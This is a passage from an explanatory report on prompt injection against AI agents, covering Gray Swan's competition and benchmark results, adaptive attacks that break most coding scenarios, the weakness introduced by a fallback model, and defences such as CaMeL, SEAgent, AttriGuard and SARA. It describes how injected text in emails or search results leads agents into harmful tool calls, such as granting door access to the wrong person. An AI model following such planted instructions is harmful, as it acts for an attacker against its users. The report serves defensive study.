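The best-known public figures come from the competition mentioned earlier, in which people tried to make agents do harm without revealing it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran it with support from government institutes and AI developers, and published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate across the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

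These percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Of the about 67,600 attempts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. That rate is higher partly because participants could recognise promising results, so the 3.2% is a better guide to how often an attempt worked.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would seldom know that much. But other rules made the attacks harder, and an attacker free of them might succeed more often. Most attacks had to leave no sign in the agent's reply. Each participant controlled only part of one document or tool result, and could not send a second message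 that built on the agent's response.

Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so participants did not appear to be running out of attacks that worked. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several developers. More capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the competition, had the highest success rate.

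All the models date from 2025, and most ran with thinking (written reasoning before an answer) turned off, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The attacks are still in use, though, because Gray Swan turned them into a benchmark.

### Results on a fixed set of attacks

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark replays successful attacks from its competitions against models that participants had not targeted. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios, which cover coding, other tool use, and computer use, where an agent operates a graphical interface. The results give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

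For Fable 5.1, that probability was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. For Opus 5, it was 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where the rate after fifteen attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

Models from other developers did worse. The strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan, which ran the tests, tested the Claude models without their prompt injection probes. Anthropic understands that the other models ran on their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Extra safeguards would normally lower the rate, so this difference in test conditions is unlikely to explain Anthropic's lead.

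Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts, much lower than the 4.8% reported in September. The model had not changed between the two reports, but the test had. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in the July version, and Anthropic left out some older models that recent competitions had targeted.

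The models' safeguards also differed. In July, Gray Swan tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards. By September, Anthropic required outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on. These classifiers detect requests in risky fields such as cybersecurity, and when one flags a request, an older model answers it instead.

Anthropic does not separate the effects of these changes. In the September test, Opus 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 faced the same attacks, and Fable 5.1's rate was about a fifth of Opus 5's. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% in July with Fable 5.1's 1.0% in September would understate that difference by showing only a halving.

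### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails once can send another email or plant text on another page. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is:

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that every attempt fails. For Opus 5 in September, $p$ was 0.4%, so the chance of at least one success in fifteen independent attempts would be $1-0.996^{15}$, or about 5.8%. The measured figure was 4.8%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even 0.35%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.4%, would give 5.1%.

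A more likely explanation is that some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. As an invented example, suppose an attempt succeeds 4% of the time in one scenario out of ten, and never in the other nine. The average is still 0.4%. With fifteen attempts, the attacker has a 46% chance of succeeding in the weak scenario but still no chance in the other nine, so the average is 4.6%.

This holds in general. If $p_i$ is the probability of success in scenario $i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over $n$ scenarios, then:

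$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

For more than one attempt, the two sides are equal only if every scenario is equally vulnerable. Attempts within one scenario may also be similar, so that a model that resists the first is likely to resist the next. The table compares the formula with results from both cards.

| Test and model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts, measured | Fifteen attempts, if independent |
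|---|---|---|---|
| September, Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| September, Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| September, Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| July, Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| July, Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The smallest percentages are rounded too heavily to analyse in much detail. But the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is large enough to suggest that its weaknesses were concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

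VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection attacks in graphical interfaces. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, a success without safeguards would have been almost certain well before the 200th. The two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. Without safeguards, the attacker therefore probably succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed on every attempt in the other three.

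The average success rate can overstate or understate the risk to a company deploying an agent. The risk is lower than the average suggests if the company's use resembles the scenarios where no attack succeeded, but an attacker who keeps trying may be almost sure to succeed if it resembles one where attacks often worked.

### When the attacker can practise

A fixed set of attacks tests a model only against methods that people have already found. Anthropic warns that such tests "can provide a false sense of security", because a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. Nasr and colleagues argued for stronger tests in *The attacker moves second* (2025). Once a defender has committed to a defence, an attacker can study it and look for a way round it. Citing that work, Dziemian and colleagues write that the latest adaptive attacks easily bypass defences with a reported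 attack success rate of 0%.

Anthropic's adaptive tests use Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and advice from people. In the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the newest models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

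The Fable 5.1 card reports results for two versions of this attacker. Gray Swan trained the second for longer and on a more varied set of attacks. All figures in the table are for models with thinking turned on, and the percentages are shares of attempts.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, stronger attacker with probes |
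|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but it was the most vulnerable model in the table against the stronger attacker in the same scenarios. A low success rate for attacks in an adaptive test may therefore mean only that the attacker needed more training.

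The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate by more than three quarters for Fable 5.1 and by about four fifths for Opus 5, but by only a fifth for Sonnet 5. They made little difference to the number of scenarios the attacker could break. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios without probes and in 36 with them. Such screening makes each attempt less likely to work, so it is most useful where an attacker gets few attempts or where someone notices the failed ones.

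Anthropic describes the test conditions as highly permissive and doesn't expect such rates in practice. A real attacker usually can't train on the exact task the victim's agent will perform, and 200 attempts would give the victim many chances to notice. These are reasonable objections to treating 56.87% as a forecast, but they don't apply to every attack. Some targets are public. Khan, for example, could test his attack on a copy of Cline's repository without touching the original. An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims, so that each sees only a few. Anthropic similarly notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them.

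### The older model behind the results

Claude Opus 4.8 answered many of the requests in these tests in place of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has a cybersecurity classifier meant to stop people from using the model for serious cyberattacks, and when the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The same happens in Anthropic's products. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

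With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. This implies that roughly 89% of the attempts that reached it succeeded. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, so the overall success rate of 56.87% describes the whole arrangement and is a poor measure of Fable 5.1 alone.

The zero is not a fair measure of Fable 5.1 either, because the model answered only the requests that the classifier let through, and those may have contained weaker attacks than the requests it blocked. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, so it may have been more effective against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5.1. Testing Fable 5.1 with the classifier off would show how well the model resists attacks on its own, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on.

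The fallback, a safeguard against a different kind of misuse, seems to have made Opus 5 more vulnerable to prompt injection as well. In July's coding test, before Anthropic included the fallback, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts. In September, with Opus 4.8 providing 57% of the valid responses, the rate against the earlier attacker was 2.68%. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

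Falling back to another model mattered a great deal against the adaptive attacker, but the fixed benchmark did not reveal this weakness. On that benchmark, attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that fell back and in 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

### Tests of complete products

A product usually has several defences, so its users face less risk than test results for the model alone suggest. Anthropic tested its browser agents in 110 environments containing attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each. With probes turned off, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts, and at least once in 10 environments. With auto mode, which combines the probes with a check on outgoing tool calls, none succeeded.

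These added layers can stop attacks that the model alone does not. In July's results for Anthropic's earlier models, from a version of the test with 129 environments, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. A weak model in a well-defended product may therefore be safer than a stronger model with no other protection.

If the 110 environments were a random sample of similar situations, a result of zero would still allow for weaknesses in nearly 3% of such situations by the usual 95% standard. More importantly, the testers had developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, not against Fable 5.1 with auto mode running. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode in which no attack succeeded in 720 runs. A researcher's targeted attack later worked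 roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The small sample makes that rate imprecise, but one reliable attack is enough to show that the earlier result of zero did not mean the product was secure.

### Newer models

The Fable 5.1 figures are recent, but Anthropic has since released two more leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. That is a modest standard, given how Opus 5 did against the stronger attacker. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

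*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports two robustness scores that OpenAI published for the model in October, 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The remaining 2.87% is close to the 3.1% that Gray Swan measured for a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests are different, so the similarity is not evidence that the newer model has failed to improve. The gap between GPT-6 Sol's two scores is more informative, and fits the view that a model has more trouble with instructions hidden in material it has to read than with instructions typed to it openly.

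Google's Gemini 4 family also appears to resist most known attacks. PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in showing that models remain vulnerable. If the claim is right, it matches the pattern in Anthropic's results, in which a model withstands the established tests until someone designs a harder one.

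Many of the public figures depend on the methods of one company, Gray Swan, which ran the competition, built the fixed benchmark and made Shade. Reflection, which develops open-weight models (which anyone can download), also had Gray Swan test its model, according to the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026). Sharing one tester makes results easier to compare, but any type of attack that Gray Swan overlooks could be missing from all of them.

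### Is the problem nearly solved?

The evidence is most encouraging for particular products. Anthropic's attack success rates on the fixed benchmark fell within a few months to around one in a thousand for a single attempt. With auto mode on, no attack in the browser test succeeded against Fable 5.1. Most injections that companies have found on the public web are crude, and the best current models probably ignore nearly all of them. An ordinary user who asks an agent running one of these models to read an ordinary web page faces a small risk.

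People who consider the problem unresolved can cite the same card, in which an attacker with enough training broke 36 of 40 coding scenarios even with probes running. Nothing indicates that this attacker was the strongest possible. Training and marking also leave the underlying cause in place, because they make a model less likely to follow injected text but do not give it a separate channel for data. David C's doubt that prompt injection can ever be fully mitigated does not depend on any particular success rate.

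The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. Falling success rates on known attacks are good evidence that mass, untargeted attacks are becoming less effective, but weak evidence about someone who studies one valuable target for weeks. Even low rates may be too high when the number of attempts is very large. At 0.1% per attempt, an attack tried once on each of a thousand agents would succeed once on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

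Results from people attacking the latest product would help settle the matter. Anthropic used to publish the results of a live bug bounty, in which participants attacked its newest model directly, but it had not finished setting one up when it released Opus 5. For now, optimism seems justified about low-risk tasks in the best-defended products, but it would be a mistake to let an agent make irreversible changes based on these rates alone.

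### Agents that share an environment

None of the prompt injection tests in the Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 cards involves agents that share files, credentials or memory. In each test, an attacker tries to make one agent take a harmful action, so the results do not show what would happen if other agents relied on that agent's work. Gray Swan's competition also ended after a single turn. Anthropic acknowledges that its broader audit of Fable 5.1's behaviour has "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios".

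A low rate for one agent therefore doesn't imply a low rate for a group, because the attacker only needs the weakest agent that can reach something valuable. The fallback to Opus 4.8 shows that even a product that appears to use one model can also use a weaker one. Companies often have a cheaper model do the reading for a team of agents, as in Wang and Mannby's experiment. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 is better at resisting injected instructions. For such teams, this may matter more than progress in the orchestrator's model.

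Screening may also work less well between agents. A probe that inspects tool results will check a message from another agent only if the harness delivers it as a tool result or the developer extends the screening to messages. Even if it does, the first agent may already have rewritten the attacker's request as an ordinary report that no longer looks like an injected instruction. The forged records that misled agents in Wang and Mannby's experiment never contained an instruction.

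## Can a system check a tool call before it runs?

Training and screening aim to stop the model from proposing a harmful call. A check on the call itself happens just before the harness runs it, so it can help even when an attacker has already caused the model to propose a harmful call. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) points out that this suits teams that build on a provider's model, because they can control which actions the model may take even though they cannot change how it interprets its input.

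### Complete mediation

Surapani and colleagues argue that prompt instructions and trained habits do not count as enforcement, because the model may not comply and leaves no record of a decision. Enforcement needs a separate component that can block or change a call, request authorisation and record the outcome. They would still train models to resist attacks, so the component has fewer bad calls to catch.

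A component that checks tool calls works only if no call can bypass it. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, which means checking every access every time. To meet it, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) requires an agent's harness to let the model reach tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor, which decides on one request at a time. If the harness normally runs several calls at once, it has to submit them to the monitor one after another. The paper also requires the monitor to approve each read before the content enters the model's prompt.

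A harness that checks and then runs every call and fetch meets these conditions. The conditions are not met if the agent uses a browser that the monitor doesn't control, or if a memory carries text from one session to another. Claude Code's unchecked file reads, mentioned earlier, are another such gap.

A system with complete mediation still needs a way to tell permitted calls from violations. CaMeL uses a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted, SEAgent uses fixed rules, AttriGuard replays the agent's decision, and SARA searches for independent support. The earlier example illustrates the differences. The user wants the quarterly report sent to Alice, but the search result contains an instruction to send a copy to a stranger as well.

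### The AgentDojo and AgentDyn tests

Researchers have tested all four designs on AgentDojo, a simulated environment from 2024 with 74 tools for office work, Slack, travel and banking. Each attack case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, and places the attacker's text in something the agent will read. The attack success rate is the share of these cases in which the attacker reaches that goal. Researchers also measure useful work, the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. They need both figures because a defence that blocked every tool call would stop every attack but also prevent useful work.

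Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo is too predictable, because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. To pay a bill in a named file, for instance, an agent can decide at the start to read the file and then send the money. Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice to log in before paying. The tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo.

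Papers that use these benchmarks do not always run the same tests. The AttriGuard paper excludes AgentDojo cases outside its scope, which leaves 92 tasks and 882 attack cases. The SARA paper uses four wordings of each attack, which makes 3,528 cases, and its version of AgentDyn has 141 tasks and 5,202 attack cases. The models and settings differ too, so a lower attack success rate in one paper doesn't show that its defence is better than another paper's.

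### CaMeL: a plan fixed in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the model that plans the task away from anything an attacker could have written. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains that in CaMeL a privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a detail from free text, such as a date in an email, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model that only processes text.

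Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. The division protects the sequence of steps, but an attacker's text could still change a value that one step passes to the next. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

In the report example, the program would contain a search and one message to Alice. The privileged model never sees the search result, so the stranger's request cannot add a second message. The message to Alice still has to pass the policy. That policy might accept a file identifier from an untrusted search because the user named the recipient, or it might deny the call because the file's label does not list Alice as a reader.

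Ji and colleagues showed that an attacker can change the arguments in CaMeL's tool calls. In their example, a homeowner asked an agent to give a relative access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL produced the right plan, but an attacker's text in the message changed the ID, and the wrong person got access. A policy based on the source of the ID would not easily prevent this, because the user had told the agent to take it from that message.

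CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in published tests, but agents using it complete fewer tasks and take much longer. When He and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, none of their attacks succeeded. The share of tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 38.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 59.8% to 37.0% with Llama 3.3 70B. The average time per task under attack rose from 11 seconds to 165 with Gemini, and from 14 to 105 with Llama.

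*ToolFence* (2026) attributes the delay to the length of the programs, the need to rewrite them after errors, and the extra calls to the quarantined model. Small models may be unable to write a working program. In a harmless task described in *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL called the small model Qwen3-1.7B 30 times and never ran a tool.

### SEAgent: rules the agent cannot change

Mandatory access control, a long-established method in operating systems, requires programs to obey central rules that they cannot alter. Ji and colleagues applied it to agents in January 2026 with a system called SEAgent.

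Before SEAgent can check tool calls, someone has to label every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels record whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. They also record whether its results are trustworthy and whether they are personal. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has moved between them and their tools. Before a tool runs, ordinary software compares the path in the graph that led to the call with a list of rules. Depending on which rule matches, the software denies the call, allows it or asks the user.

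One of the basic rules denies sensitive write or execute actions that follow unfiltered outside content. Another stops an unverified agent from triggering any tool above low sensitivity, even through other agents. That rule would have prevented the front-door attack described earlier, because an unverified agent began the path to the lock.

The basic rules don't check the recipient, so they treat a message to Alice and a message to the stranger the same way. If the labels mark the search results as unfiltered outside content and sending mail as sensitive, SEAgent denies both messages. If the labels mark the results as trusted and not personal, no rule matches and SEAgent allows both by default. An operator could add a rule that checks the recipient's address, which might allow messages to colleagues and block messages to outsiders.

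SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. Ji and colleagues did not report how well the agent completed legitimate tasks on that benchmark, so it is unclear how many legitimate calls the rules would have blocked there. They measured usefulness on API-Bank, a set of 214 harmless tasks, where the average share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%.

SEAgent took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average to check its rules. Its memory component uses a language model to choose what to carry over from earlier requests. On API-Bank, the full system took about one to four seconds longer per task than an unprotected agent.

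### AttriGuard: replaying the decision

AttriGuard, which He and colleagues published in March 2026, tests whether the agent would still propose a call if the untrusted content had less influence over the agent. It does not use a fixed plan or list of rules.

When the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard pauses the call and prepares a second version of what the agent has read. A helper model rewrites the untrusted text to keep the facts but weaken the instructions. Structured data becomes plain sentences, and an order to the reader becomes a statement that the text contains such an order. AttriGuard gives this version to the agent's model, along with the agent's actual past actions, and compares the calls the model now proposes with the original call.

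If the same call appears in the replay, AttriGuard lets the original run. If the replay contains no call to that tool, AttriGuard blocks the original and reminds the agent of the user's task. If the replay uses the same tool with different arguments, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the request.

The agent itself still works from the original text, so it keeps details the task needs that the rewriting can lose. When the researchers ran an agent on the rewritten text alone, useful work was 61.76%, compared with 70.59% when they used that text only for checking.

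In the report example, the replay should reproduce the call that sends the message to Alice, because the user asked for that message and the rewriting keeps the file's identifier. The replay should not produce the message to the stranger. But it does contain a call to the mail tool, so the language model that compares arguments has to decide whether to allow the message to the stranger.

AttriGuard stopped every attack on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B when the attacks used four fixed wordings. Useful work fell by about 3% on average across the researchers' tests, but by roughly 20% for Llama on travel tasks, which can require up to 18 tool calls. Time per task about tripled, and token use doubled with Llama.

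He and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack on 61 cases, using a program that had information on how AttriGuard worked and could make 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in four cases with Gemini (6.56%) and six with Llama (9.84%). Against three other defences with Gemini, not including CaMeL, it succeeded in 29.5% to 82.0% of cases. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a particular website. Looking something up is a plausible step in many tasks, so the agent proposed the same visit in the replay.

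Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, use replays in a similar way, but if a call depends on suspicious content, their system cleans the content and lets the agent revise the call so that the task can continue. They observed no successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark, with false alarm rates of 2.06% to 5.15% on harmless tasks.

### SARA: independent support for each call

SARA, the August 2026 defence from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, enforces that paper's distinction between influencing a call and authorising it. It first turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted operations, what they may affect and any details the user gave. A language model called the probe then reads each tool result without seeing the user's goal. If the text alone would be enough to prompt a tool action, SARA records the suggested tool, arguments and values. It doesn't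 classify the text as malicious, because helpful instructions also suggest actions.

After the probe has flagged something, SARA fully reviews every call with outside effects, and some calls that only read. A call $c$ needs three kinds of support:

$$\text{Auth}(c) = G(c) \land C(c) \land A(c)$$

$G(c)$ is true if the operation and its target fall within the contract. $C(c)$ is true if the objects the call depends on came from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded. $A(c)$ is true if every argument comes from the user's request, those earlier calls or a harmless default. If any of the three is false, SARA rejects the call and returns the reason to the agent, so that the agent can try another way.

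The message to Alice passes because the user supplied the action and the recipient, and an authorised search supplied the file. The message to the stranger fails because no independent source supports the recipient. Under SARA's rules, repeating a suggestion does not turn it into permission. This could cause a mistake if the planted request named the file by its identifier, because SARA might then record the identifier as a suggestion and reject the message to Alice too.

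The researchers tested SARA on both benchmarks with two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In these four main settings, between 0.06% and 0.63% of attacks succeeded with SARA, compared with 15.79% to 33.28% without a defence. The 0.63% rate is about 33 successful attacks out of 5,202. Useful work fell by 6 to 12 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini used about twice as many input tokens on attacked tasks.

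The 0.63% ceiling does not hold for every model. With Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded 1.64% of the time on AgentDojo and 1.75% on AgentDyn. The ceiling also does not cover adaptive attacks, because the tests used four fixed wordings.

SARA also does not fully review every call. All calls pass through it, but they take a quick route without the full review until the probe flags something. If the probe misses a planted instruction and nothing else triggers a review, the call that follows runs without one.

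### What the checks cost in useful work

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also tested CaMeL and AttriGuard on the same tasks and attacks as SARA, which allows a fairer comparison. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by useful work.

| Test and model | No defence | CaMeL | AttriGuard | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.79% / 72.46% | 0.11% / 40.94% | 0.48% / 59.06% | 0.06% / 66.67% |
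| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.07% / 65.01% | 0.12% / 25.30% | 1.02% / 47.04% | 0.17% / 56.03% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.28% / 87.68% | 0.28% / 71.74% | 0.68% / 80.43% | 0.62% / 81.16% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.91% / 78.96% | 0.21% / 49.41% | 1.17% / 64.30% | 0.63% / 67.14% |

All three defences stopped the great majority of attacks, but they differed much more in how many tasks they let the agent finish. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate in three settings, but it reduced the share of tasks completed by 16 to 40 percentage points. AttriGuard reduced it by 7 to 18 points. SARA's developers ran this comparison and chose the attacks and models, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

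Papers can report very different token use for the same defence. In this comparison, CaMeL used about twice as many input tokens as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, but He et al. measured more than ten times as many with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

SARA's developers also tested the system with parts removed, and the results show the trade-off between blocking attacks and completing tasks. Without the final check on arguments, the agent completed about 3 percentage points more of the harmless tasks, but attacks succeeded 2.49% of the time on AgentDojo and 2.73% on AgentDyn. When SARA could no longer use earlier calls as evidence, attacks succeeded slightly less often, but task completion on AgentDyn fell from 56.03% to 49.17%. The agent needed that evidence to justify file identifiers and other details that the user could not have supplied.

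When a call is blocked, the agent must also find another way to finish the task, and some models are bad at this. On AgentDyn, SARA reduced useful work by 13 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 12 for Qwen3-32B. He and colleagues suggest asking the user about a suspicious call instead of blocking it. This would let the agent finish some of the tasks it would otherwise fail, but it would also depend on the user noticing what is wrong.

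Li and colleagues think specially trained models may be more practical than external checks. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, completed 55% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks, while the ordinary Llama completed 10%. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 8.98% of the time. Some of the gain in completed tasks may be unrelated to security, because He and colleagues found that the training also taught the model to format its tool calls correctly. An attack success rate near 9% would be too high for an agent that makes payments, but a developer can use such a model and check its calls as well.

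### Rules that someone has to write

CaMeL's labels have no effect unless a policy uses them. *MetaPI* (2026) ran CaMeL with its default policy, which allows every call, so all the protection came from the fixed plan. In the report example, this setup would still keep the stranger from adding a message, but it would not block the call if the attacker's text led the quarantined model to pick the wrong file for Alice.

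Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against attacks that adapt to the defence in use. CaMeL was the most effective overall, although it reduced useful work more than any other defence on four of the five models. The researchers explain that designs that track the flow of information can resist reworded attacks, provided their policies are correct.

Writing correct rules requires knowledge of every tool. For SEAgent, Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels, then corrected them by hand. In one version of the API-Bank test, SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", before trying to record health data or register an appointment. The researchers say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these errors. But anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, so the new label would also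 let an attacker's edit lead to a sensitive action.

The default for tool calls that match no rule matters as much as the rules. SEAgent allows these calls, so a harmful call goes through if nobody thought to write a rule against it. Denying them would prevent this but would also block legitimate tasks that nobody foresaw.

CaMeL also requires developers to specify the format of each tool's results, because its planner has to write code that reads those results before any are available. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add this information to every tool description to get reasonable performance. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time task for a given set of tools. It would be harder for users who keep connecting new tools from different suppliers.

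### Tasks whose steps nobody can know beforehand

A fixed plan works well for a request such as paying the bill in a named file, but it fails when the agent discovers a necessary step along the way, such as logging in before it can pay. In Li and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack with all four models in the main comparison but completed none of the tasks. SARA's developers also found a large loss in task completion, but CaMeL still completed 25% to 49% of tasks in their larger version of AgentDyn, so the complete failure may partly reflect the choice of tasks and the setup.

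Other designs that plan ahead have similar trouble. Tool Filter, a defence in Li and colleagues' study, chooses the tools for a task at the start and removes the rest. It often removed tools that the agent later needed. With GPT-4o, useful work fell from 53.33% to 8.33%.

Users cause part of the problem by leaving decisions to the agent. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups by how much the request specifies. Requests in the first group give the action and all its details, those in the second give the action but leave details such as an amount to a document, and those in the third tell the agent to do whatever a document says. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time in the third group, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two. The researchers note that people typically leave at least some details to the agent.

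Three defences that restrict tool calls kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in all three groups. For many of the open-ended requests, two of these defences allowed only tools that read information. This prevents an attacker from making changes, but also prevents the agent from carrying out the document's legitimate instructions.

The best choice therefore depends on the agent's task. An agent that processes invoices the same way every day loses little by following a fixed plan, and a mistaken payment could be expensive. An agent that books travel needs to respond to what it finds, so its operator would have to accept a less strict check or confirm the important steps.

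### Checkers that are themselves language models

An attacker's text may also manipulate the checker that reads it. AttriGuard relies on language models to rewrite content and compare arguments, and SARA relies on one to detect suggested actions. In He and colleagues' adaptive test, none of the attacks that directly targeted the rewriting and judging succeeded, which the researchers attribute to these models' narrow tasks and short inputs. They do not claim that AttriGuard is provably secure.

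Ma and colleagues found a clearer weakness in DRIFT, a defence that combines planned restrictions with a language model that looks for conflicting instructions. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT with each of three models, though it stayed below 10% with all three. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, the rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

CaMeL and SEAgent make their final decisions with ordinary software, which does not follow injected instructions, but language models still supply some of its input. CaMeL's quarantined model can extract the wrong value, and a wrong label can make SEAgent's rules allow a dangerous call. SARA can misjudge what the user permitted.

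### When one system serves several users

All of these checks require the system to identify whose request it is enforcing. Ji and colleagues tested existing defences in a simulated home where owners and guests had different rights. Some defences failed when the system did not keep users' contexts separate, so a guest's text could lead to an action that only an owner may request. They presented individual cases and did not measure how often this happens.

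Defences against indirect injection commonly treat the user as trustworthy and everything else as suspect. That assumption fails when several users with different rights share one agent. If a harness combined an owner's request with a guest's, SARA could derive a single contract from both and enforce it correctly. SEAgent keeps a separate history for each user to prevent this mixing.

Messages between agents raise a similar problem, because a check on one agent may not show who authorised a request from another. SEAgent traces requests across agents, but Ji and colleagues tested this only in a case study. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* distinguishes giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL from also restricting what the agents may send one another, since separate copies alone place no extra limits on their messages.

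## How far does separating the agents help?

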